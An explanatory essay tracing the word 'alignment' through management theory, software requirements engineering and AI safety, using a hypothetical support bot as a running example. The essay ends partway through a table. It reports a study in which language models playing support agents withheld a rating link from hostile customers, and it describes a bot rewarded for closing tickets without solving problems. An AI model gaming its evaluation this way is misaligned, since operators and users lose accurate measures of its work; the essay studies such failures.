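# How the word "alignment" changed meaning between management, software engineering and AI safety

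## What "alignment" says, and the different failures it can name

In ordinary English, alignment means arrangement in a line or agreement between parties. Three professional fields have given the word technical meanings. Since about 1990, managers have used "strategic alignment" to mean the fit between a firm's strategy, its organisation and its information technology. Software engineers adopted the word in the 2000s, using "requirements-test alignment" to mean coordination between the people who define what software must do and the people who check it. AI researchers have commonly used "AI alignment" since about 2014 to mean the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend or value, though they dispute the exact definition.

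These problems call for different remedies. Two departments that work from different plans need a meeting or perhaps a new reporting line. If people already agree on what a machine should do but it pursues the wrong goal, they need to change the machine's goal, and another meeting won't do that. Because all three fields use the word "alignment", readers can easily mistake a failure of people to act together for a failure of a machine to pursue the intended goal, or the reverse. Distinguishing the two requires a few definitions, mostly from economics and organisation theory.

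### A relation with two places

"Aligned", like "parallel", needs a second term. "The system is aligned" is incomplete until the speaker says what the system is aligned with, which is why Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, ask what is aligned, and to what.

In "X is aligned with Y", both X and Y can be very different things. X may be a single AI model, a group of models, a department or a whole firm. For Y, LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, stresses the choice of person, because a model can be well aligned relative to its developer and misaligned relative to the people it affects. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, stresses whether Y is that person's instruction, intention, preference, interest or value. A person's instruction can conflict with their interest, so "aligned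 with the user" is still ambiguous.

### One support bot, three failures

Imagine a company that puts a bot on its customer-support chat. The owners, the head of support and the engineers all want it to solve customers' problems. Solved problems are hard to count, so the engineers reward the bot for every ticket it closes. In training the bot can settle on either of two policies. Policy X sends a stock answer and closes the ticket. Policy Y works on the problem and passes the ticket to a person when it gets stuck. For every 100 customers, the results are these:

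| | Policy X | Policy Y |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tickets closed | 100 | 70 |
| Problems solved | 40 | 65 |
| Tickets closed with the problem unsolved | 60 | 5 |

Training on closures favours X, which closes 100 tickets to Y's 70. Everyone at the company would have chosen Y, which solves 65 problems to X's 40. This is a value-specification failure, in which a system pursues something other than what the people who set its goal meant, because they wrote the goal wrongly or the system learned it wrongly. The engineers could try to repair the reward by subtracting a penalty *p* for each ticket closed with the problem unsolved. X then scores 100 − 60*p* and Y scores 70 − 5*p*, so Y scores higher once *p* exceeds 30/55, or about 0.55. But to apply the penalty, somebody has to find out which problems the bot solved, and the engineers counted closures because that is hard to find out.

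The same difficulty arises with commercial products. Intercom, which sells a support bot called Fin, counts a "resolution" when the customer confirms the answer was satisfactory or leaves without asking for more help. Some of the people who leave got what they came for, but others have presumably given up. Intercom openly labels these departures "assumed" resolutions, and its definition isn't evidence that Fin behaves like policy X.

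Customer ratings would not be a safe substitute. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) had language models play a start-up's support agent and told them to share a rating link at the end of each conversation. One simulated customer was friendly and the other belligerent. A model that withheld the link more often from the belligerent customer counted as gaming its specification, which means scoring highly on the evaluation by doing something its developers or users did not intend. This was one of eight settings, and every frontier model in the study gamed its specification at least some of the time in most of them. The models date mostly from 2025, and the researchers kept several settings artificial to make them easy to run, so the rates are a poor guide to how often deployed bots misbehave. However, the behaviour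 is clearly not limited to one developer's models.

A model can also learn the wrong goal when the reward is right. Suppose the engineers had rewarded solved problems, but had trained the bot only on password resets, where a closed ticket is nearly always a solved problem. The bot might still have learned to close tickets, and nobody would notice until it handled a billing dispute. AI researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, in which a model behaves competently in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal.

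A coordination failure occurs when people who would all do better by acting together fail to do so, for lack of information, trust or incentive. This can happen even when the bot's goal is sound. For example, the support department might have the bot promise refunds within five days, while the finance department pays them in ten. Finance could easily have paid in five days, and support would have been content to promise ten, but neither asked the other, so customers start to complain on the sixth day. Game theorists would say that the departments have two equilibria available, one where both use five days and one where both use ten, and have reached neither.

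Management research makes a similar distinction. In *The Two Facets of Collaboration*, a review of work on alliances between firms, Gulati, Wohlgezogen and Zhelyazkov (2012) separate cooperation, which depends on the "alignment of interests", from coordination, which is the alignment of actions. Partners who want exactly the same thing still have to agree on who does what, and by when. Gulati and colleagues trace coordination failures to limited attention, cultural differences and rigid routines. They discuss practical remedies such as formal procedures, shared conventions and staff whose job is to talk to the other side. They note that economists use "coordination failure" more broadly, to include cases where people hold back resources from an effort that would benefit them all. For example, two departments might both gain from a shared refund calendar, but each leaves the tedious work of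 filling it in to the other. A definition that mentions trust and incentive as well as information covers both uses.

In the last version of the story, the head of support earns a bonus for every closed ticket, knows the figures in the table, and orders policy X. The engineers build what the head ordered. The head is paid for 100 closures instead of 70, and the owners lose 25 solved problems. This is a conflict of interest, and better information alone does not resolve it because the head gains from a policy that harms the owners.

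*Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) gives two examples that show why talking would fix the refunds but not the problem with the head of support. In the first, a firm called Rayco must give Sally either a demanding job or an undemanding one, and only Sally knows whether her ability is high or low. Rayco wants to match the job to her ability. If her ability is high, the demanding job is worth 2 to her and the undemanding one 0. If it is low, the demanding job is worth 0 and the undemanding one 1. Sally therefore wants the match too, so she tells the truth and Rayco can believe her. The second example changes one payoff, making the demanding job worth 2 to Sally even if her ability is low, perhaps because it pays better. She will now claim high ability either way, so Rayco learns nothing from her claim. The head of support, who is paid per closure, is in the same position and will tell the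 owners under both X and Y that the bot is serving customers well.

Real cases often mix the two. Farrell (1987), in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, studied firms deciding whether to enter a market with room for only one of them. He found that talking could help the firms coordinate partially, but never completely if their interests conflicted even slightly. If support mildly preferred five days for refunds and finance mildly preferred ten, the two teams could discuss it and still not agree on a number.

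The owners' trouble with the head of support is also a principal-agent problem, the difficulty of getting someone (the agent) to act for you (the principal) when the agent has other aims or knows more than you do. *Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) gave a classic account of it for shareholders and managers. It defines agency costs as the sum of what the principal spends on monitoring, what the agent spends on guarantees of good conduct ("bonding"), and the loss that remains after both. Here the owners might pay someone to reread a sample of closed tickets, the head might set aside part of the bonus to cover tickets that customers reopen, and some customers would still not get the help they needed.

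LaCroix explains that, in the economists' model, conflicting incentives are neither necessary nor sufficient for a principal-agent problem. If the owners could see everything the head sees, they could in theory write a contract that made Y the better choice for the head, however far apart their aims. And a head who fully shared the owners' aims might still choose X because the owners had not passed on something they knew. The problem comes from delegation itself, which can go wrong through conflict, poor coordination or a badly stated goal.

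LaCroix extends the framework to AI, with the bot as the agent, but notes that a program has only the objective people gave it, while an employee also has their own aims. A badly specified objective is therefore enough to cause the problem in a program. This explanation fits the bot with the closure reward, but it fits the password-reset bot less well because nobody gave that bot the goal it learned.

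### The two-question test

Given some harm, two questions go a long way towards sorting these cases:

1. Would the harm have happened if all the people had agreed and shared what they knew?
2. Would it have happened if the system had done what its goal-setters meant?

If nobody had noticed the gap between closing and solving, the answer to question 1 is yes for the closure reward, because the people already agreed and pooling their knowledge would have changed nothing. The answer to question 2 is no, because a bot that did what they meant would have followed policy Y. For the refunds, the answers are reversed. One phone call would have prevented the complaints, and the bot was already doing what support meant it to do, which was to promise five days. The bonus case has the same answers as the refunds. A head of support who agreed with the owners would have ordered Y, and the bot did what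 the head, who set its goal, intended.

Two more pairs of answers are possible.

| 1. Harm despite agreement and shared knowledge? | 2. Harm despite a system that did what its goal-setters meant? | What failed | Support-bot version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | No | The specification | Closure reward; nobody saw the flaw |
| No | Yes | The people, through coordination or conflict | Refund dates; the head's bonus |
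| No | No | Both, and either repair would have been enough | Closure reward; a colleague saw the flaw and the engineers never heard |
| Yes | Yes | Neither, and neither repair would have helped | Honest advice about a charger with an undiscovered defect |

The no/no row is probably common in real companies, because somebody on the support desk has usually seen the same customers come back. Arguing over whether such a failure was "really" technical or organisational makes little sense, because better communication would have led the engineers to rewrite the reward, and they would not have needed to rewrite it if the bot had pursued the intended goal.

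In the yes/yes row, the bot tells customers that they can leave a charger plugged in overnight. Everyone at the company and the manufacturer believes this, but an undetected defect starts a fire. Großmann insists that an aligned system can still cause harm, by accident or through effects outside the system, so harm alone does not establish misalignment. He also argues that individually aligned systems can form a harmful collective. Suppose every airline runs an honest rebooking bot, and after a storm all the bots send their passengers to the same few trains. Each bot did what its airline intended. Whether agreement among "all the people" would have helped depends on who is included. The staff of one airline could not have solved the problem by agreeing among themselves, but the airlines together could have shared out the seats.

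The refunds and the bonus are still in the same row, but we can separate them by asking whether every party would have accepted the repair. Support and finance would both have accepted a common date. The departments with the unfilled calendar would both have accepted a rule that bound them equally, even though neither would start alone, so theirs is a coordination failure too. The head of support would have refused policy Y, which costs the bonus on 30 closures. One has to specify the repair before asking, though. If the owners offered a flat payment equal to the old bonus on 100 closures, the head would lose nothing by switching, and the owners would get 25 more solved problems for the same money. The head might well accept that, but it works by changing what the head earns, whereas the refunds needed only a phone call.

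The weak point of the test is the word "meant". Großmann observes that an intention can be an explicit instruction, a broader goal, an expected consequence, or an outcome the person would have endorsed, and that almost any harm can be called "unintended" unless someone specifies the intention beforehand. In the refund case, support instructed the bot to say "five days", but presumably also wanted customers to hear the truth. Judged by that broader goal, the bot did not do what its goal-setters meant, and the case moves to the no/no row. The bonus case also moves there if the owners, and not the head, count as the goal-setters. Großmann advises judging as negligence law does, by what people could know in advance. That guards against hindsight, but it does not settle whether the instruction or the broader goal counts as the intention, or whether the head or the owners count as the goal-setters.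 Two people can therefore apply the test correctly to the same facts and get different answers.

### Who suffers which failure

In the examples so far, the machine has had the specification failure and the people have had the coordination failure, but the reverse can happen just as easily. A company that set a closure target for human staff could also end up with policy X. *Semantic Reward Collapse and the Preservation of Epistemic Integrity* (2026 paper) describes almost exactly this case in a list of institutions that drift towards their metrics. The list includes software organisations that optimise ticket closure rates instead of reliability and hospitals that optimise satisfaction scores instead of diagnostic accuracy, though it offers these as illustrations, without measurements. Unlike the bot, an employee may know that the target is wrong and meet it anyway for the pay, which adds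 a conflict of interest to the specification failure.

Machines can fail in the same way as support and finance did. In *The Collaboration Tax*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) took 32 tasks that a language model can usually solve alone, split the information for each task between two copies of the same model, and let the copies exchange messages. They scored each set-up from 0 to 1, averaged over 50 runs, and defined the "collaboration tax" as the solo score minus the pair's score. The weakest of the eleven models lost roughly half of their solo success, and more capable models lost less. In many failed runs, a copy asserted facts that neither had received, or neither copy asked the other for a fact it lacked. The copies had no rival interests, and one copy with all the information could do the task, so neither conflict nor lack of ability explains much of the loss. Adding instructions to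 the prompt to prevent these lapses closed a substantial part of the gap. The strongest models in the study, such as GPT-5, are more than a year old, and current ones may well lose less.

Both failures also occur together. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of how AI agents fail, reports an analysis by Cemri and colleagues of seven popular frameworks for dividing a task among several language models, tested on more than 200 tasks. In one breakdown, faults in specification and system design accounted for about 42 per cent of the failures. That category is broader than wrongly written goals, since it includes ambiguous roles and missing rules for when to stop. About 37 per cent came from poor coordination between the models, including lost information and conflicting assumptions, which Cemri and colleagues call "inter-agent misalignment".

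## Management: from "fit" to strategic alignment, 1960s to the present

Managers adopted "alignment" while the word was spreading through academic writing in general. In *Alignment*, a 2025 post on the linguistics blog Language Log, Mark Liberman searched Google's index of research literature for the word in five-year periods. He also searched for "results", a common word in research papers, to check how much the index had grown. The table compares some of his counts for the two words.

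| Years | Hits for "alignment" | Hits for "results" | "Alignment" per 100 "results" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1970–74 | 19,000 | 200,000 | 10 |
| 1980–84 | 56,900 | 355,000 | 16 |
| 1990–94 | 207,000 | 362,000 | 57 |
| 2000–04 | 644,000 | 799,000 | 81 |
| 2010–14 | 1,220,000 | 760,000 | 161 |
| 2020–24 | 967,000 | 1,800,000 | 54 |

Liberman called this a quick scan, and the figures are rough. They cover every sense of the word, including the alignment of wheels and of DNA sequences. The table also implies that researchers used "results" less in 2010–14 than in 2000–04, which is hard to believe. Still, a search engine's quirks are unlikely to explain growth this large, and the growth came before "AI alignment" was a common phrase. Liberman suspects some influence from Dungeons & Dragons, in which a character's "alignment" is its moral outlook, but he offers no evidence.

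Sociologists had given the word two technical senses by 1976. Language Log's follow-up post, *Interpersonal and socio-cultural alignment*, quotes at length from "Aligning actions", a paper published that year by Randall Stokes and John Hewitt. They studied what people say when a social situation goes wrong, such as excuses, apologies and disclaimers. Such talk aligns people with one another by letting them continue what they were doing together. It also aligns conduct with culture by dealing with the gap between what someone did and what others consider normal or desirable.

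Liberman thinks the cultural sense is exactly what AI researchers now mean by the word. The two are close, since both compare behaviour with a standard that people hold. However, Stokes and Hewitt studied how people smooth over a departure from the standard, for example by apologising for being late, whereas AI researchers want to prevent the departure.

### Fit, goal congruence and Kerr's folly

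Management writers of the 1960s mostly spoke of "fit". The business historian Alfred Chandler argued in 1962 that a firm's internal structure has to suit its strategy. If a company expands from one product to ten, for example, a head office that still approves every price will slow it down. In 1967 the sociologist James Thompson wrote that an organisation's survival depends on the "co-alignment" of its technology, surroundings and design. He added that each of these changes at its own rate, so managers have to keep adjusting the match.

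Chandler and Thompson wrote about structures, while accountants had a separate term, "goal congruence", for arrangements under which employees who pursue their own goals also serve the firm's. Steven Kerr's "On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B" (1975) explains how easily such arrangements go wrong. The article became so well known that a management journal reissued it as a classic twenty years later. In that version, Kerr (1995) begins by observing that monkeys, rats and human beings all try to find out what earns a reward, then do it or pretend to, often neglecting everything else. One of his examples is the university that hopes for good teaching but rewards its staff almost entirely for research.

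This is a value-specification failure among people, like a ticket-closure target for human support staff. It is also a principal-agent problem, because the professors have their own careers to think of.

Kerr wanted organisations to bring their rewards into line with the behaviour they hoped for. *On the folly of hoping for A* (2008), a chapter on management control, criticises accounting researchers for taking this advice too narrowly. They came to treat the "reward system" as little more than incentive pay, and to assume that measuring and paying for a behaviour was enough to get it. A university following this narrow version might pay professors for high student ratings, and would then have to worry about how they got them.

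### The Strategic Alignment Model

In the 1980s, the managers who ran companies' computer departments were already using "alignment", mainly to describe their department's place in the firm. Leonard and Seddon (2012), in *A Meta-model of Alignment*, found an early use in surveys by the Society for Information Management, a professional association. One of the key issues managers named in the 1984 survey was "aligning the IS organization with that of the enterprise", where IS stands for information systems. The issue was whether the computer department sat in the right part of the organisation to serve everyone else.

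John Henderson and N. Venkatraman of MIT's Sloan School of Management gave the word a much wider meaning. Their 1989 paper, *Strategic alignment*, proposed a "process model" for integrating information technology with business strategy. Their 1990 paper, also titled *Strategic Alignment*, set out what they called the Strategic Alignment Model. The most cited version appeared in the *IBM Systems Journal* in 1993. IBM also paid for the research.

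They started from a change in what firms used computers for. A payroll system runs much the same way whatever the firm's strategy, but systems that automate the rest of the business have to follow that strategy. By 1990 some firms were also using technology to compete, so a new technical capability could be a reason to change the strategy. Managers who saw technology only as a support service would miss this possibility.

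The model sorts a firm's choices into four domains:

| | Business | Information technology (IT) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **External: position in the market** | Business strategy | IT strategy |
| **Internal: how the work gets done** | Organisational infrastructure and processes | IT infrastructure and processes |

Both strategies cover scope, distinctive strengths and governance, here the choice between working alone and using contracts, partners or joint ventures. The internal domains cover work processes, skills, and the structure of the organisation or of its computer systems. Strategic fit is the match within a column, between what a firm attempts in the market and what it can do internally. Functional integration is the match within a row, between the business and its technology.

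Henderson and Venkatraman illustrate the domains with several examples, including American Express. The company's business strategy for its charge card relied on approving purchases quickly and sending customers copies of their receipts with the monthly bill. Both were becoming difficult. The card had no preset spending limit, so approving a purchase typically took longer than with a rival's credit card, and a customer who had to wait might switch. Paper receipts were becoming too expensive to handle. The company's IT strategy was therefore to use an expert system (a program that applies specialists' rules) to help authorise purchases, and equipment to scan, store and laser-print the receipts. This changed the internal IT domain, because somebody had to develop, maintain and control the new systems.

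Henderson and Venkatraman distinguish three ways of relating the domains, which differ in how many domains they link. **Bivariate fit** links two neighbouring domains. American Express would have achieved it between its two strategies by choosing an expert system to meet the card's need for fast approvals. If the planners had stopped there, they might have bought a system that nobody in the company could maintain. Adding more pairs does not necessarily help, since a plan that suits one pair can conflict with a plan that suits another.

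**Cross-domain alignment** links three domains in sequence. A planner can start in any of the four boxes and go round the table in either direction, which gives eight possible sequences. Henderson and Venkatraman concentrated on the four that start from a strategy, and gave them new names in the 1993 article:

| Name in 1990 | Name in 1993 | Sequence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strategy implementation | Strategy execution | Business strategy → organisation → IT infrastructure |
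| Technology leverage | Technology transformation | Business strategy → IT strategy → IT infrastructure |
| Technology exploitation | Competitive potential | IT strategy → business strategy → organisation |
| Technology implementation | Service level | IT strategy → IT infrastructure → organisation |

American Express is their example of technology leverage. That sequence leaves out the organisation. For example, a planner who follows it has no particular reason to ask whether the staff who approve purchases will need different skills once a program advises them.

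**Strategic alignment** proper covers all four domains. In its weak form, planners work through the domains in one direction. In its strong form, they consider both directions, which makes them question the choice they started from. At American Express, planners might have started again with the approval staff and asked whether better training would speed up approvals more than a program could. Henderson and Venkatraman expected the strong form to work best, but warned that it takes a lot of time and money.

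They had seen a firm go wrong because its planners never checked whether it could turn its IT strategy into working systems. The planners used technology exploitation and then strategy implementation, which together covered all four domains but checked the link between business strategy and organisation twice. The project ran into trouble when it had to move from one generation of systems to the next, and the managers judged the process ineffective.

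By the two-question test, this looks like a coordination failure, since the firm's technical staff could presumably have warned the planners if the process had given them a chance to. The model is much less useful for understanding conflicts of interest. It includes structures, processes and skills, but not what a manager stands to lose if the plan changes. If a head of data processing resists a new system because it would shrink the department, the resistance appears in the model only as poor fit.

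### How researchers measured it

Henderson and Venkatraman had not yet tested their propositions in 1990, and testing them required a way to measure how aligned a firm was. One approach, called a fit model, is to describe the business strategy and the IT strategy separately and then calculate how well they match. Leonard and Seddon list a 1997 study by Chan and colleagues among the early work that related the two strategies this way, using typologies, or sets of standard strategic types.

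Sabherwal and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of Strategic Alignment on Firm Performance*, give the arithmetic for assigning a firm to a type. They used three types of business strategy. Defenders protect an established market, Prospectors look for new ones, and Analyzers do some of both. Each type has an ideal profile on six attributes, with values of 0.5 for high, 0 for medium and −0.5 for low. The distance between a firm and a profile is

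√[(*d*₁² + *d*₂² + … + *d*₆²) / 6],

where each *d* is the gap on one attribute. Suppose a firm misses the Defender profile by 0.2 on three attributes and by 0.4 on the other three. The squares add up to 0.6, so the distance is √0.1, or about 0.32. If the firm is further than that from the other two profiles, it counts as a Defender. The researchers classified 2,224 firm-years (one firm in one year) and got 804 Defenders, 931 Analyzers and 489 Prospectors. Once they know a firm's type, researchers can ask whether its IT strategy is one that suits a Defender.

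Luftman's *Assessing Business-IT Alignment Maturity* (2000) looked at management practices instead. It rated firms on six criteria: communication, measurement of the value of IT, governance, partnership, scope and architecture, and skills. *Identification of IT-Business Strategic Alignment Maturity Factors* (Sledgianowski et al., 2004) lists Luftman's five maturity levels. At the lowest, business and IT are not aligned. In the middle, the firm has established alignment and directed it at business objectives, and at the top, the two sides plan together and adapt to each other. Luftman first tried the method on 25 Fortune 500 companies. He modelled it on the Capability Maturity Model, a scale from Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, so management research was borrowing from software engineering.

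Luftman's scale mostly measures whether people coordinate, while a fit model measures whether their plans go together, so the two can give different results for the same firm. Departments that meet every week and trust each other would do well on several of Luftman's criteria, but could still agree on technology that doesn't suit the strategy. Departments that never speak could have matching plans by luck.

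### Does alignment improve performance?

Some researchers reported that aligned firms did better, but others found no improvement or even a decline, which they called the "alignment paradox". Leonard and Seddon report, for example, that Palmer and Markus found no benefit from alignment in a 2000 study of speciality retailers that used technology to respond quickly to demand. One explanation is that a firm can tailor its systems so closely to its current strategy that it struggles to adapt when the market changes.

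Gerow's doctoral dissertation, *IT-Business Strategic Alignment* (2011), combines the results of 64 studies in a meta-analysis. The table shows her average correlations, corrected for statistical errors, with the number of studies in brackets. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

| Alignment between | Financial performance | Productivity | Customer benefit |
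| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Business strategy and IT strategy | 0.43 (22) | 0.55 (12) | 0.28 (4) |
| Organisational and IT infrastructure and processes | 0.32 (6) | 0.35 (6) | 0.48 (4) |
| Strategies and infrastructure | 0.29 (7) | 0.37 (4) | 0.33 (2) |

All nine averages are positive, and Gerow concluded that there is no alignment paradox at the level of the firm. But the results behind the averages vary a lot. For the two strategies and financial performance, the pair with the most studies, she estimated that the middle 80 per cent of true correlations run from 0.11 to 0.76. Several of the other averages come from only a handful of studies, and Gerow advised caution with them.

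Much of the variation comes from how researchers measured alignment. In the nine studies that used fit models, the correlation between strategic alignment and financial performance was 0.27. In the thirteen that used questionnaires to ask managers how aligned their firm was, it was 0.56. Squaring these correlations shows that alignment can statistically account for less than a tenth of the differences in performance in the fit-model studies and nearly a third in the questionnaire studies. Managers may be more inclined to describe their firm as aligned when it is doing well. The fit-model results also differed by no more than sampling error would explain, while the questionnaire results varied widely. The lower correlation is therefore probably the better estimate.

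Even the 0.27 figure doesn't show that alignment causes good results. Gerow points out that firms that perform well may have more money to spend on alignment.

She also looked at "social alignment", which is the understanding, knowledge and commitment that executives share about business and IT strategies. Its correlation with the match between the two strategies was 0.63 across 25 studies. Here the method made an even bigger difference. The correlation was 0.68 in studies that used questionnaires and 0.27 in the four that used fit models. It was also higher when a single respondent answered for the firm (0.65) than when researchers questioned a matched pair (0.49). It seems that one executive answering alone tends to see more harmony than two executives do.

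Jason Thatcher, who had co-chaired Gerow's dissertation committee, later worked on a study of when alignment helps. In *The Effects of Business-IT Strategic Alignment and IT Governance on Firm Performance*, Thatcher describes it as examining firms with proactive strategies. Temple University's *Is IT-Business Strategic Alignment Really That Important?*, a summary for general readers, reports that better structures and processes for running IT could improve or impair performance, depending on how closely the IT and business strategies matched. This is plausible, since a firm that carries out its IT plans well will do so even when the plans are wrong. A stronger shared understanding of IT's role reduced the problems caused by misalignment.

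### Ciborra's objection

Claudio Ciborra, an information-systems scholar at the University of Bologna, doubted that there was anything to measure. In *De profundis?*, Ciborra (1997) argued that strategic alignment was close to a truism, since hardly anyone would advise a firm to buy technology that works against its strategy, but that it was far from the reality of everyday business. When he looked at working firms, he could not find the two things that managers were supposed to align. Managers improvised and muddled through, and researchers tidied this up and called it strategy. The technology "drifted" because people adapted it, worked around it and used it in unplanned ways. For example, a firm might install software to help its staff share knowledge, then find that they feared it would be used for central surveillance.

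Ciborra thought the researchers had been misled by their own diagrams. They had drawn strategy and technology, two messy activities, as boxes joined by a line, and were now struggling to measure "the strength of the line". Managers could use the diagram as a reminder that the two ought to match, but not to decide what to do day to day. By his account, academics and consultants met at a Californian resort in early 1994 and worried about how to tell whether a firm was aligned. In 1995 a manager at IBM's consulting group privately doubted that the research would lead anywhere, and the company soon stopped paying for it.

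He proposed that researchers study the daily work that makes technology useful, which he called "care", and the slow "cultivation" of technology that nobody fully controls. Cultivation can even depend on misalignment. In an example he takes from Itami and Numagami, Toyota invested in production technology to cope with short-term problems such as small production runs. The technology could do much more than Toyota needed at the time, and it later helped the company compete internationally. A planner who insisted on a close match with existing strategy might have rejected some of those investments.

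Ciborra also used the word in a sense taken from sociologists of technology such as Michel Callon and Bruno Latour. For them, alignment occurs when one actor's interests become another actor's behaviour, and an actor can be a person, an organisation or a machine. If the first actor is a person and the second a machine, this is close to what AI researchers would later mean. But the sociologists thought technology could also shape people's behaviour, and Ciborra asked "who is aligning whom?" Once enough firms have adopted a technical standard, for example, people have to fit their plans to it.

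His view that the research programme had collapsed was premature. Leonard and Seddon cite a 2007 bibliography of 150 papers on alignment, and many more have followed. His doubts about measurement seem better founded. If alignment were easy to observe, fit models and questionnaires should not produce figures as far apart as 0.27 and 0.56. But nine fit-model studies agree closely, so they are presumably measuring something.

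Simonsen's *How do we take Care of Strategic Alignment?* (1999) replied to Ciborra with a case from a small public organisation. As part of planning new software there, designers examined how it would relate to the organisation's strategy. They found that the system the organisation believed it needed was irrelevant, and that the organisation needed others nobody had thought of. They also found reasons to question the strategy itself. The case answers the charge that alignment is only a line on a diagram, though one project cannot show that the approach works in general.

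Other researchers have accepted much of the criticism. In *A Co-evolutionary Perspective on Business and IT Alignment*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) reviewed 42 papers that treat alignment as "co-evolution", in which business and technology keep adapting to each other and managers combine formal plans with improvisation. They accept that technology drifts, and that more alignment does not always help and can occasionally harm performance. Co-evolution is more realistic than a one-off match between two plans, but harder to test, because almost any change in a firm could count as adaptation. Only nine of the 42 papers used quantitative methods, and only four dealt with how to put co-evolution into practice.

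### What managers mean by it now

Alignment between business and IT is still one of executives' main concerns, according to Zhang and colleagues, but the term has broadened since the 1984 survey. Leonard and Seddon note that later surveys define it as IT being in harmony with the strategies, goals and needs of the business, wherever the IT department sits. In everyday office speech the word often means little more than agreement. A reader of Language Log who works in technology raised a concern with a manager, who replied, "I am totally aligned with you."

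Managers and consultants also apply the strategic sense to AI. When they say "AI alignment", they may mean that a company's AI projects fit its business strategy, which has little to do with whether an AI system pursues the goals people intended. Suppose the company with the support bot competes on fast, cheap service. It chooses a bot for that reason, connects it to the customer records and trains its staff to take over the difficult cases. All four of Henderson and Venkatraman's domains match, and a consultant could reasonably call the project aligned. But if the engineers reward the bot for closing tickets, it may still send every customer a stock answer, whether or not that solves the problem.

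The reverse can happen too. A bot might solve customers' problems exactly as its engineers intended, at a company whose strategy is to offer personal advice from human experts. An AI researcher would find nothing wrong with the bot's goal, but a strategy consultant would question the purchase because the bot doesn't fit the company's strategy.

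## Software engineering: alignment as coordination, validation as meeting the real need

Software engineers have worked on both kinds of problem, and until recently they mostly used different words for them. "Validation" meant checking that a product meets people's real needs, and "alignment" meant getting the people and documents in a project to fit together. Software engineers therefore already knew a large part of the problem AI researchers now call alignment, under the name "validation". But they assumed that somebody writes a system's behaviour, which isn't true when the system learns it from data.

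### Building the right product

The usual way of telling validation from verification comes from Boehm (1984), in *Verifying and Validating Software Requirements and Design Specifications*. He suggested a question for each, and GlobalSpec's textbook *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* repeats them. In validation, engineers ask "am I building the right product?" and in verification, "am I building the product right?" Steve Easterbrook (2010) recalls in *the difference between verification and validation* that he drafted an explanation of the two terms for NASA in the 1990s, where he warned that verification helps to establish whether software is of high quality but does not ensure that it is useful.

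Boehm's questions don't explain how a correctly built product can be the wrong one. Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave worked that out in the 1990s. Zave recalls that they were puzzled by basic matters, such as what it means to refine a requirement, and felt unable to write meaningful specifications until they understood them better. Their best-known paper on the subject is "Four dark corners of requirements engineering" (1997).

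Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, explains the central idea with a lift. He separates the machine, which is the programmed computer, from its environment, which is the part of the world where people will judge its effects. What customers want is in the environment. They want the lift to come when they press the button, and they don't care what the computer's memory contains. But the computer is connected to the environment at only a few points, such as the motor switch and a sensor at each floor. Engineers therefore need three descriptions:

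- the **requirement** *R*, which is what the customer wants to be true in the world;
- the **domain knowledge** *W*, which is what is true of the world whatever the machine does (Jackson writes *E* for this, and others write *D*);
- the **specification** *S*, which is what the machine must do at the points where it is connected to the world.

The three should fit together in what requirements engineers call a satisfaction argument:

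*W*, *S* ⊢ *R*

The symbol ⊢ means that *R* follows logically from *W* and *S*, with no further knowledge of the environment. Suppose the customer's requirement, *R*, is that a rising lift stops within half an inch of the floor. In Jackson's example, the floor sensor comes on when the car is 8.25 inches below the floor, and the car rises another 8 inches after the motor stops. These facts belong to *W*. The specification, *S*, is to stop the motor when the sensor comes on. The car then halts 8.25 − 8 = 0.25 inches below the floor, which meets the requirement.

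Suppose the brake wears, and the car rises 10 inches after the motor stops. It halts 1.75 inches above the floor, and passengers start to trip. *R* fails because *W* is false, but an engineer who tests the program against its specification will find nothing wrong, since the computer has done exactly what *S* requires.

A false *W* contributed to a fatal accident. In *What are requirements?*, Easterbrook (2004) gives a simplified account of the software that controls an aircraft's reverse thrust, which slows it after landing. The requirement was that reverse thrust be available if and only if the aircraft was moving on the runway. The software could not detect this directly, but it could detect pulses from sensors on the wheels. The specification therefore made reverse thrust available if and only if the wheels were turning, assuming (*W*) that they turn if and only if the aircraft is moving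 on the runway. In September 1993, a Lufthansa flight touched down very lightly on a wet runway in Warsaw, and the pilot could not engage reverse thrust. The aircraft overshot the runway and caught fire, and two people died. Easterbrook calls the failure to deploy reverse thrust a major factor, though not the only one.

The support bot with the closure reward has the same flaw. Its engineers assumed, perhaps without noticing, that a closed ticket is a solved problem. Easterbrook points out that machines do not usually have access to the things that define their purpose, so engineers nearly always have to specify something else and hope that achieving it also serves the purpose.

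Domain knowledge can also be true in one place and false in another. In Easterbrook's example, a password system keeps strangers out of an office, where people are used to remembering passwords and keeping them secret. The same system fails in a care home where residents share their passwords because they can't remember them. Jackson adds that installing a system changes its surroundings, so *W* must describe the world as it will be after installation, and human habits are hard to predict.

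### When the requirement itself is wrong

All three descriptions can fit together and still leave people with something they didn't want. Van Lamsweerde's *From Worlds to Machines* gives the example of a car that releases its own handbrake. The requirement is to release the brake when the engine speeds up, as it does when a driver presses the accelerator to set off. The sensors work and the software follows its specification, so the car meets the requirement. But on a hot day the air conditioning comes on, the engine speeds up to power it, and the brake releases although the driver doesn't want to move.

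One could also blame this on a false *W*. If the requirement had been to release the brake when and only when the driver wants to start, the error would be believing that an engine speeds up only when someone presses the accelerator. Van Lamsweerde links satisfaction arguments in this way, so that each requirement supports a broader one. Whether the engineers got the requirement or the world wrong therefore depends on how broad a goal they started from. Großmann's distinction between an instruction and the broader goal behind it raises the same difficulty.

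The chain, however long, ends in something people want, and engineers can learn what that is only from people. Easterbrook concludes that validation is always subjective, because two people can disagree about what the requirements are or about what is true of the world.

### How much of AI alignment this covers

Easterbrook divides verification and validation into four checks. The support bot could fail any of them.

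| Check | Easterbrook's term | How the support bot could fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does the program satisfy its specification? | Verification | The engineers specify solved problems, but the bot learns to close tickets |
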